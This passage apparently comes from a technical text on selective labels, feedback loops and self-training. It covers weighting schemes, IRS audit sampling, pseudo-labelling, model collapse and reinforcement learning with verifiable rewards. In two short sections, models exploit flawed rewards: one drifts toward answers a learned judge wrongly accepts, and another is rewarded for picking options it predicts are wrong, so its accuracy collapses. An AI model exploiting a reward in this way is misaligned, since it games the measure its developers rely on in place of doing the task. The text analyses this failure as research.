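The researchers then trained three ECG models on real emergency patients who had undergone catheterisation. Among catheterised patients, the models had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770 for predicting who would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. Among untested patients, they scored 0.381 to 0.478 for predicting death or another major cardiac event within 30 days. In a second test, models trained to recognise heart attacks that tend to show on an ECG scored 0.680 to 0.709 among untested patients. A model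 trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310.

Selective testing may not explain all of this reversal, because the researchers had to use different outcomes for tested and untested patients. Among tested patients, the unstable-angina model also tended to give lower scores to those who later had cardiac events than to those who did not (AUROC 0.402). Still, a hospital that evaluated its model only on tested patients would not have seen the problem.

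### When weights help training

A model can also train on weighted data. Instead of minimising its total error on the checked cases, it minimises

$$\sum_i \frac{D_i\,\ell_i}{p_i},$$

where $\ell_i$ is its error on case $i$. On average, this equals the total error on all cases, including those nobody checked. The price is instability. The parcel office's ten random labels would carry 91 per cent of the total weight, and its 100 labels would be worth only

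$$\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1000^2}{90 + 10 \times 91^2} \approx 12$$

equally weighted ones.

Whether weighting the checked cases is worthwhile depends on the model. Revelas and colleagues showed for insurance claims that the selection cancels out of the calculation if the selection uses only recorded features and the model has the right formula. If the formula is wrong, an unweighted model fits the checked cases as well as it can, even if that makes it fit the unchecked cases worse.

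Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, studied this choice for learners that pick cases one at a time from a fixed pool. The simple weights are not quite right there, because the learner can't pick the same case twice. If it picks $M$ of $N$ cases, and the case it picked at step $m$ had probability $q$ of being the next pick, the correct weight is

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q} - 1\right).$$

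With 100 cases and ten picks, a first pick that had a 5 per cent chance of being selected gets a weight of 0.27, and one that had a 0.2 per cent chance gets 4.6. If all remaining cases are equally likely to be picked at every step, every weight is 1.

In a test with linear regression, the data did not follow a straight line and the learner tended to select unusual points. The line fitted without weights followed those points too closely, while the weighted line came close to the one that all the labels would have given. But in neural networks with about 80,000 parameters, trained to recognise images, the weights usually made the results slightly worse.

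Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to two errors that partly cancel. Active learning picks hard cases, which makes the model's average error look too high, while a flexible network fits its training data too closely, which makes its error look too low. Correcting only the first error leaves nothing to offset the second. Linear regression hardly overfits, so the correction does it little harm. A fraud office with a large neural network should therefore compare weighted and unweighted training before choosing.

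This conflict doesn't arise when testing a finished model on cases that were not in its training data. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the weights for such tests because computing them takes almost no extra work.

### Adding predictions to the weights

A model's predictions can make the weighted estimate less noisy without making it biased. Let $f_i$ be the predicted chance that case $i$ is fraudulent. The office adds up the predictions for all cases and uses the checked ones to correct the total:

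$$\sum_i \left[f_i + \frac{D_i}{p_i}\,(y_i - f_i)\right].$$

If the model predicts zero for every parcel, this is the ordinary weighted estimate. If the predictions are good, the differences $y_i - f_i$ are small, so multiplying a few of them by 91 adds less variance. If the model predicted the true fraud rate on each route, the standard error for the 910 parcels would fall from nearly 90 to about 32.

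This estimate is *doubly robust*, which means that it is right on average if either the probabilities or the predictions are right. Suppose the true selection probability is $\pi_i$ but the office believes it is $p_i$, and the true chance of fraud is $\mu_i$. If the selection does not depend on anything unrecorded, the average error for case $i$ is

$$\left(\frac{\pi_i}{p_i} - 1\right)(\mu_i - f_i).$$

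If the probability is off by 10 per cent and the prediction by 10 percentage points, the estimate is off by only one point. But if both are badly wrong, the estimate can be too. A hospital that uses only ECGs would get both wrong for patients with normal readings.

The formula can also be used to choose which cases to check. When $p_i$ is small, case $i$ adds roughly $(y_i - f_i)^2/p_i$ to the variance. For a fixed number of checks, the variance is smallest when $p_i$ is proportional to the typical size of $y_i - f_i$. If the score $f_i$ is accurate, that size is $\sqrt{f_i(1-f_i)}$, so a parcel with a score of 50 per cent should be about five times as likely to be checked as one with a score of 1 per cent.

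Zrnic and Candès (2024) built a method on this idea in *Active Statistical Inference*. The method collects labels mainly where a model is uncertain, uses the model's predictions elsewhere, and gives valid confidence intervals. They report the same accuracy with far fewer labels than methods that fix the sample in advance. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to quantities calculated from pairs or larger groups of cases. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) lets the model retrain as new labels arrive, as a customs model would.

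The method is weak when the model is confidently wrong. Parcel E, which contained smuggled medicine, had a score of 0.03 per cent. If parcels scored at 50 per cent had a one in ten chance of being checked, E's chance would be about 0.35 per cent. If officers did open it, the estimate would jump by almost 290 frauds. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores lead to noisy estimates and wide intervals. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses the problem by learning a smoother rule for allocating labels, chosen to minimise variance.

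### Guesses and bounds for missing outcomes

A bank that has never lent below its cut-off has no labels for applicants there, so it has nothing to weight. Lenders often guess the missing outcomes instead, which is called *reject inference*. The alternative is to treat the accepted applicants as if they represented all applicants. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, warn that testing a model this way can be highly misleading, especially about how fairly it treats different groups.

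The simplest way to fill in the missing labels is to assume that every refused or unchecked case had the same outcome. This worked for Carcillo and colleagues' unchecked card payments because so few of them were fraudulent. If the parcel office labelled its unopened parcels as honest, about one in ten labels would be wrong. Most of the wrong labels would be on parcels from the new route, so the model would learn to rate that route as safe.

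De-Arteaga and colleagues fill in an outcome only where experts almost always agree. For each report to the child-maltreatment hotline, they predicted the chance of an investigation. If it was below 5 per cent, they accepted the call workers' implied judgement that the child was not at risk. This corrected the model in the simulation where workers were always right to dismiss such reports. With the workers' real decisions, it made no difference to overall accuracy, partly because few reports fell below the 5 per cent threshold.

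Experts can also agree because they share a mistake. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point out that observed outcomes alone can't rule this out. Their later method checks whether an apparent consensus comes from many experts or a few.

Reject inference guesses whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes the decisive test of these guesses, which is to compare models on a random sample of applicants whose real outcomes are known. Few lenders have such a sample, because collecting it means lending to people they expect to default. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) concludes that reject inference offers modest gains and that correcting how lenders evaluate their models is much more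 promising.

When neither weights nor guesses are justified, an organisation can still calculate bounds. If the parcel office opens only the top 100 parcels and finds 60 frauds, the other 900 contain between 0 and 900, so its recall is between 6 and 100 per cent. If it assumes that unopened parcels are no more often fraudulent than opened ones, the lower bound rises to 10 per cent. Such bounds can be too wide to guide a decision, but they accurately reflect how little the records contain. The worst-case loss for refused loan applicants uses similar limits in training.

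### Averages that come out too low

Random exploration gives every group some chance of being checked, but simple averages can still be wrong if earlier results influence how often the office checks each group. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that such averages tend to be too low if two conditions hold: a better record never makes a group less likely to get the next check, and a group's record doesn't affect the choice among the other groups. The paper shows that greedy selection, epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling and a common upper-confidence rule all meet these conditions.

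Their smallest example has two groups with fraud rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The office checks each group once and gives a third check to the group with the better result, or to the first group if they tie. The second group gets the third check only if its own result was a fraud and the first group's was not. Its average then has an expected value of

$$\mu_2\left[\mu_1 + (1-\mu_1)\,\frac{1+\mu_2}{2}\right] = \mu_2 - \tfrac12\,\mu_2(1-\mu_2)(1-\mu_1).$$

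When the true rate is 20 per cent in the first group and 40 per cent in the second, the estimates average 16.8 and 30.4 per cent, so the second is almost ten points too low. The hot stove effect causes these errors.

The office underestimates each group's fraud rate on average, but if it reports the rate of whichever group currently leads, that figure will usually be too high. This is the *winner's curse*, the tendency of whichever option looks best to be overrated. Both can be true because the leader changes from one run to the next.

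Weighting each result by its selection probability at the time removes the bias, but it can increase the total error. In simulations of epsilon-greedy with 8 to 40 draws, Nie and colleagues found that weighting raised the mean squared error to between 2.4 and 4 times that of simple averages. Drawing two samples each time, one to guide the next choice and one for the estimate, also removed the bias but raised the error by up to 35 per cent. Their own method, which adjusts the estimate for the whole sequence of choices, removed at least 82 per cent of the bias and reduced the error in every case. But it requires the exact selection rule and some deliberate noise in the choices, so nobody can apply it afterwards to ordinary records. With epsilon-greedy, the bias nearly vanishes over long runs, so it matters most for new groups with few checks.

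### Raising revenue and measuring unpaid tax

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has to find unpaid tax and estimate how much it misses. It has traditionally run two sets of audits, one aimed at risky returns and one drawn at random within groups of taxpayers. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs.

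Adaptive Bin Sampling predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would bring in, then groups returns with similar predictions into bins. For each audit, it draws a bin, with higher probability for bins with higher predicted revenue, and picks a return from that bin at random. One setting controls how strongly predicted revenue affects the draw, and another sets a minimum probability for every bin. Because the selection probabilities are known, weighting each audited return by the inverse of its probability gives an unbiased estimate of unpaid tax.

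The researchers replayed the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, so the outcome of every return in the sample was known. Each simulated year had more than 10,000 returns, of which a rule could select 600 for audit, and the results became available a year later. Each rule ran 20 times on different subsets of the returns. In the table, bias is the average error in the estimate of unpaid tax, and spread is its standard deviation between runs.

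| Selection and estimate | Revenue | Bias | Spread | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions, model's estimate | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Epsilon-greedy, model's estimate | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from random audits only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
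| Adaptive Bin Sampling, for a steadier estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

All the rules except fully random selection raised similar revenue, with overlapping confidence intervals. Always choosing the cases with the highest predictions raised the most, as it often does when cases vary widely, but it produced an estimate of unpaid tax that was wrong by 16 per cent. The IRS at the time estimated annual unpaid tax at $441 billion, so an error of that size would be about $72 billion. Choosing a tenth of the audits at random reduced the bias to 6 per cent.

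The closest estimates were biased. Measured by root-mean-square error, which combines bias and spread, epsilon-greedy with the model's estimate was typically about 10 per cent off, while the steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling was about 25 per cent off. Henderson and colleagues still consider the biased estimates unacceptable for many public agencies. An agency can calculate the likely size of a random error and shrink it with more audits, but it can't measure a model's bias without a random sample. The researchers suggest that using a model to assist the weighted estimate, as the doubly robust formula does, might reduce its variance.

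The IRS has since changed its random audits in a partly similar way. *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes two samples for the 2021 tax year. For the first, models group returns by how much they might reveal about new kinds of non-compliance, and the IRS draws 1,500 at random from the groups, so every return has a chance of being selected. The second is 2,500 returns likely to need a large correction. The smaller random sample makes the estimates less certain. The IRS used to audit more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed a tax credit for low earners, but the new design includes fewer than 500 of them.

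Random selection can't correct errors in the labels. Examiners miss some unpaid tax even in the returns they audit. According to GAO, the statistical adjustment for the missed tax nearly doubles the estimate of tax that individuals underreport, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year.

### What to record

All these corrections depend on information that an organisation can easily lose. For every case, checked or not, it should save the features and score at the time, the model version, and the selection probability. A retrained model will give the same parcel a different score, so nobody can reliably reconstruct the probability later. For each checked case, the organisation should also record whether the model or an officer chose it, the result, and the date of the result. If an officer opened a crate on a hunch, its selection probability is unknown, and the organisation should exclude it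 from any weighted estimate.

The organisation also needs a standing random sample for testing. The parcel office could reserve five of its ten weekly random checks for this and use the other five for training. After a year, it could use the reserved checks to estimate the weekly number of frauds among the 910 parcels with a standard error of about 17, compared with 12 if it used all ten checks. If the model trained on the reserved labels, its test results would overstate its performance on new parcels. Once the office has finished comparing models on an old set of labels, it can release them for training and test the next version on newer ones.

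Good records and regular tests take staff time, and agencies may put them off. In 2024, GAO found that no set of IRS documents held everything an analyst would need to run or update the models behind the new random samples. By August 2025 the IRS had filled most of the gaps, but its work on a process for validating those models had been on hold since at least May because of other priorities. The Treasury's inspector general for tax found in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) that the IRS also had no process for checking whether the models that choose ordinary audits worked better than the methods they replaced. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that staff cuts have left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support its AI tools.

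## Models that train on their own labels and outputs

In most of the loops described so far, the model selected the cases but the labels came from outside, for example from an officer's inspection or a borrower's repayments. Some models also supply their own labels. In *pseudo-labelling*, a model trains on the few labelled cases, predicts labels for the unlabelled ones, and adds its confident predictions to the training data as if they were correct. It then retrains and repeats the process.

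Suppose 30 per cent of a port's furniture shipments are fraudulent, but customs officers have opened only four and found all of them honest. If their model started by treating every fraud rate as equally likely, it now estimates furniture's rate at one in six, which gives any unopened furniture shipment an 83 per cent probability of being honest. If the model labels every case it can classify with at least 80 per cent confidence, it will mark the next 1,000 unopened furniture shipments as honest, and about 300 of those labels will be wrong. After retraining on these labels, its estimated fraud rate is $1/1006$, or 0.1 per cent, although officers have opened no more shipments.

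The guessed labels also weaken later evidence. If officers open ten more furniture shipments and find three frauds, the estimated fraud rate rises to only 0.4 per cent, whereas it would rise to 25 per cent without the guessed labels.

A *soft* label records the model's uncertainty, so each unopened shipment would count as one-sixth fraudulent. This keeps the estimate from becoming more extreme. But after the same ten checks the estimate would still be about 17 per cent, because the 1,000 guesses outweigh the 14 real labels.

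### Remedies for confident errors

In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied this self-labelling form of confirmation bias in image recognition. They trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and gave it the true labels of only 500 or 4,000 images. For each remaining image, the network estimated the probability of each class, and it updated these estimates after every pass through the data.

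They tested two remedies. The first puts at least 16 images with true labels in every training batch of 100. With only 500 true labels in total, a batch would otherwise contain about one. The second, *mixup*, trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. This makes the network's predictions less confident. The table shows the share of images that each version misclassified.

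| Training method | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling alone | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| With 16 true labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

In a separate test, a network trained on only the 500 true labels had an error of 43.6 per cent, so pseudo-labelling without the remedies may have been worse than ignoring the unlabelled images.

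A fraud office couldn't copy this method directly. Each class in CIFAR-10 has the same number of images, and Arazo and colleagues penalised the network when its average predictions differed from equal shares across the classes. To set that penalty, an office would need to know the true share of fraud, which selective labels don't reveal.

*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that confirmation bias worsens as true labels become scarcer, and that better pseudo-labels early in training reduce it. *Combating Confirmation Bias* (2023) describes other remedies, such as giving uncertain pseudo-labels less weight, adjusting the confidence threshold during training, and restarting the model from scratch after each round so that old errors don't carry over.

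Korycki and Krawczyk combine pseudo-labelling with active learning for drifting data. An expert labels the cases on which the model is uncertain, and the model labels those on which it is confident. This produces more useful training labels from a small labelling budget if similar cases usually have the same label. But nobody checks the model's own labels. The model would label the parcel of smuggled medicine, which had a fraud score of 0.03 per cent, as "honest" and train on it as further evidence that such parcels are safe.

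### Model collapse and the original data

A generative model can produce whole examples as well as labels. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the previous one. Rare kinds of text disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly repetitive and strange output. Given a passage about medieval architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this deterioration *model collapse*.

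Sampling alone can make a rare type of text disappear from a model's output. Suppose 1 per cent of texts are of a certain type, and each model trains on 100 texts from its predecessor and exactly reproduces the proportions in that sample. The first sample has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of that type, in which case no later model can produce it. Eventually the type will either disappear or take over completely, and the chance that it disappears is 99 per cent.

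Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation when they kept a random tenth of the original data in every generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that developers normally add generated data to their existing data, while the collapse experiments mostly replaced the existing data.

An average shows why this matters. Let $\hat\mu_n$ be the estimate in generation $n$, and let $\varepsilon_n$ be the random error in that generation's sample, with variance $s^2$. If each sample replaces the last, the errors add up:

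$$\hat\mu_n = \hat\mu_{n-1} + \varepsilon_n, \qquad \text{total variance } n s^2 .$$

If the samples accumulate and are all the same size, the newest is only one $n$th of the data:

$$\hat\mu_n = \hat\mu_{n-1} + \frac{\varepsilon_n}{n}, \qquad \text{total variance } s^2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,s^2 .$$

After ten generations, the variance is ten times its original size if each generation's data replace the earlier data, but only 1.55 times if the data accumulate. With accumulation, it never exceeds 1.65 times its original size. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for linear regression. Accumulation also prevented collapse in experiments with models of text, images and molecules.

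The reply shows that collapse is avoidable, but the later estimates in this example are still slightly worse than the first because unfiltered output adds no information about the world.

### Three ways to filter a model's answers

Generated data can improve a model if there is a way to separate good examples from bad ones. Researchers can have a language model generate several answers to each question, keep those that pass a filter, and retrain the model on them. Zelikman and colleagues did this in 2022 with STaR, which kept the model's reasoning when it led to the correct answer.

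Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $q$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The filter accepts a correct answer with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$. If the retrained model reproduces the accepted answers in the same proportions, its new chance of being right, $q'$, satisfies

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{a}{b}.$$

The table starts from a model that is right 40 per cent of the time.

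| Filter | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | Correct after one round | Correct after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own most common answer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A learned judge that is usually right | 90% | 20% | 75% | 93% |
| A learned judge that prefers the wrong answer | 50% | 80% | 29% | 21% |
| A perfect outside check | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A model that judges its own answers gets no outside correction. If it answers a question correctly 60 per cent of the time, always choosing its most common answer would raise that to 100 per cent. Self-judgement can therefore improve average results while making the model consistently wrong on questions where its most common answer is wrong.

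A learned judge, or *reward model*, is a second model trained on people's ratings of answers. It adds information from those ratings, but it also makes errors, and each round of retraining shifts the first model towards answers that the judge wrongly accepts. The new answers may also be unlike any that people rated, so the judge has to extrapolate. *STARE* (2026) gives this risk of overfitting to a learned judge as a reason to prefer automatic checks.

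*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists checks of this kind, including whether a program passes its tests and whether a proof is valid. A proof checker verifies every step, but a test suite covers only the cases its designers thought of, and a check of the final answer does not cover the reasoning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) inspected a trained model's solutions to six of the hardest competition problems it had answered correctly. For two of the six, they found no correct chain of reasoning behind any of the right answers.

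Even a perfect filter can only select from the answers a model writes. If $q$ is zero, no correct answer reaches the filter and $q'$ is also zero. Similarly, the bank that never lends below its cut-off gets no repayment data on applicants below it.

### How reinforcement learning narrows a model's answers

Many developers now train language models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and an automatic check gives each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. A common method called GRPO then makes the answer more or less likely according to its *advantage*,

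$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If two of eight answers pass, each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure one of −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the problems with most left to teach are therefore the ones least likely to teach anything. If a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts, a group of eight will all fail 92 per cent of the time.

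Problems that the model always solves also have advantages of zero. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* suggests using a low-compute predictor to choose problems likely to have mixed results. This could save much computation, as long as the predictor also explores.

The method also favours solutions that are already common. Suppose a model solves a problem one way in six of eight attempts and another way in one. All seven correct answers have the same advantage, so the more common solution gets six times as much reinforcement.

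Researchers track this narrowing by *entropy*, which here measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token (a word or part of a word). Entropy is 1.39 if four tokens are equally likely, but 0.17 if one has a 97 per cent chance and the others 1 per cent each. Entropy can fall to a very low level during training, which researchers call *entropy collapse*. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with more severe collapse also gave less reliable probabilities, and that tokens with positive advantages were the main cause of the collapse. Its remedy is to adjust the weight of those tokens during training.

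*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes other remedies, including a bonus for high entropy and a better balance between correct and incorrect answers. Sampling answers more randomly only delays the collapse, according to *STARE*. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate how each token will change the entropy and weight it accordingly. Their method outperformed earlier ones across six mathematics and three programming benchmarks.

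But varied output is useful only if some of it is correct. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method ended with among the lowest entropy and the highest accuracy, while another kept more entropy but did not achieve the best accuracy. A fall in entropy may mean that a model has dropped errors or redundant wording. The paper calls a collapse harmful when the model loses distinct correct solutions and also either solves fewer problems when allowed many attempts or does worse on unfamiliar ones. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) target this loss by giving larger rewards to correct proofs to which the model assigned low probability. The trained model proved more theorems when allowed many attempts.

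### Better odds or new solutions

*Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. It can fall while single-try accuracy (pass@1) rises. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50 per cent of attempts and another in 2 per cent. On these two problems, its pass@1 is 26 per cent and its pass@256 is almost 100 per cent. If training raises the first rate to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent, but pass@256 falls to 50 per cent.

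Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 steadily fell. On one mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. On a set of competition problems, the original model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model could.

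Lower entropy explained only part of the loss. When the researchers made the trained model's output as random as the original's, the trained model still solved fewer problems than the original, given many attempts at each. Six training algorithms gave similar results, but training on a stronger model's worked solutions widened the range of problems the model could solve.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the view that short training mostly makes existing solutions more likely. It identified 29 school mathematics problems that a model answered correctly only after reinforcement learning, although the original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But when the researchers trained a model for 2,000 more steps after it seemed to have stopped improving, its accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, which they regard as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

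The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can lead a model to new solutions comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language based on an old computer game about sorting robots, so the model could not have seen solutions in its training data. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test problems in one family, even with 128 attempts at each, but solved them all after reinforcement learning.

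Ordinary pass-or-fail rewards did not work on their own, because every attempt failed. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. This soon stopped helping, and almost no program passed every test. They then switched to pass-or-fail rewards. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100 per cent. The trained models also coped with harder variants and new combinations of familiar skills, but still struggled with problems that needed a different kind of solution.

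Cai and colleagues made up for the lack of successful attempts by training models on a teacher's solutions. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, trained it on solutions to 20 of them, and then used reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of the 538 cases in which an original model could not solve a test problem, the new method made 226 solvable, but it also made 38 previously solvable cases unsolvable.

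Results for ordinary reinforcement learning varied widely around the average. One model's pass@256 on the 2025 questions of a mathematics competition rose from 12.2 to 36.7 per cent, above the new method's 33.3 per cent. Another model's score fell from 73.6 to 55.4 per cent on a broader benchmark. Some of the new method's gain may also come from the teacher, since Yue and colleagues had already found that a teacher's solutions extend what a model can solve.

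Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the result depends on the starting model, so the dispute has no single answer. If the model already finds complete solutions occasionally, reinforcement learning can make them common. If it has the component skills but rarely combines them, training may teach it to combine them. If it lacks the skills, it probably needs other training first.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) supports part of this account. When a model had already learned the component skills, reinforcement learning gave it a lead over its earlier version that lasted even when the earlier version was allowed many attempts. When the model lacked enough of those skills, the earlier version caught up within 32 attempts. Qu found that small models could perform every component reliably and still fail to improve if they never produced a complete solution, but that a modest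 number of worked examples combining the components made large gains possible. In a controlled experiment, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) found that adding a training stage before reinforcement learning improved results on hard, unfamiliar tasks by 10.8 per cent, compared with reinforcement learning alone using the same amount of computing.

Both sides' results therefore fit a mechanism in which pass-or-fail rewards can strengthen a correct solution only after the model has produced one, and partial credit or a few worked examples can help it produce the first. Failure in 128 or 256 attempts doesn't prove that a solution has zero probability, so part of the disagreement is about how rare a solution must be before it counts as new. Most of these experiments used small, openly available models, so they don't establish a limit for the largest ones.

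### User feedback and discarded failures

Users can also correct a model, but their feedback usually covers only the answer they received. A bank's automated system might send a customer's message to the card department and later receive feedback on whether that was right. If it was wrong, the log doesn't record which department was correct. Developers commonly retrain on the successes and discard the failures.

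Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, tested what is lost this way. A small language model sorted bank messages into ten categories and messages from a second dataset into six emotions. It mostly followed its own predictions but made 10 per cent of its choices at random, so that any option could be selected. The table shows accuracy on new messages after training on 5,000 logged choices.

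| Training data | Bank messages | Emotions |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| Successes only | 90.5% | 61.5% |
| Successes and failures | 93.1% | 82.7% |
| True labels for every message | 94.6% | 87.1% |

The difference was much larger for emotions because more than half of the logged choices were wrong, so discarding failures removed most of the data. The successes also come from messages the model could already handle, so they are a poor guide to its mistakes.

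A single failure can be very informative. Suppose a model gives three categories chances of 60, 35 and 5 per cent, and the first turns out to be wrong. The second now has a $35/40$ chance, or 88 per cent. To use failures as well as successes, Yuan trains the model to minimise

$$(r - p)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability it gave the chosen option and $r$ is 1 if the choice was right and 0 if it was wrong. Successes push $p$ up and failures push it down. Weighting the choices by their selection probabilities brought no further gain on these data.

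Using failures also made the model less overconfident. In one run, the model trained on successes alone was at least 95 per cent confident on 91.6 per cent of messages and was wrong on about 6 per cent of those. With failures included, it was that confident on 74.3 per cent of messages and was wrong on 1.4 per cent of those.

The same formula fails if a developer turns it into a reward for choosing an option. With a reward of $1-(r-p)^2$, a correct choice that the model gave a 60 per cent chance of being right earns 0.84, but a wrong choice that it gave a 5 per cent chance earns 0.9975, because the model correctly predicted that the option was wrong. In a test with this reward, accuracy on questions about the strength of a sentiment fell from 63.6 to 11.1 per cent.

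Yuan simulated the feedback from known labels and trained the successes-only model once on each dataset, so the exact differences are uncertain. Real users also make mistakes. When Yuan reversed 30 per cent of the simulated feedback on bank messages, full training reduced accuracy to 73.4 per cent, below the starting model's accuracy, because the model memorised the reversed feedback. Stopping training when the model no longer improved at predicting held-back feedback kept accuracy within about four percentage points of the result with accurate feedback.
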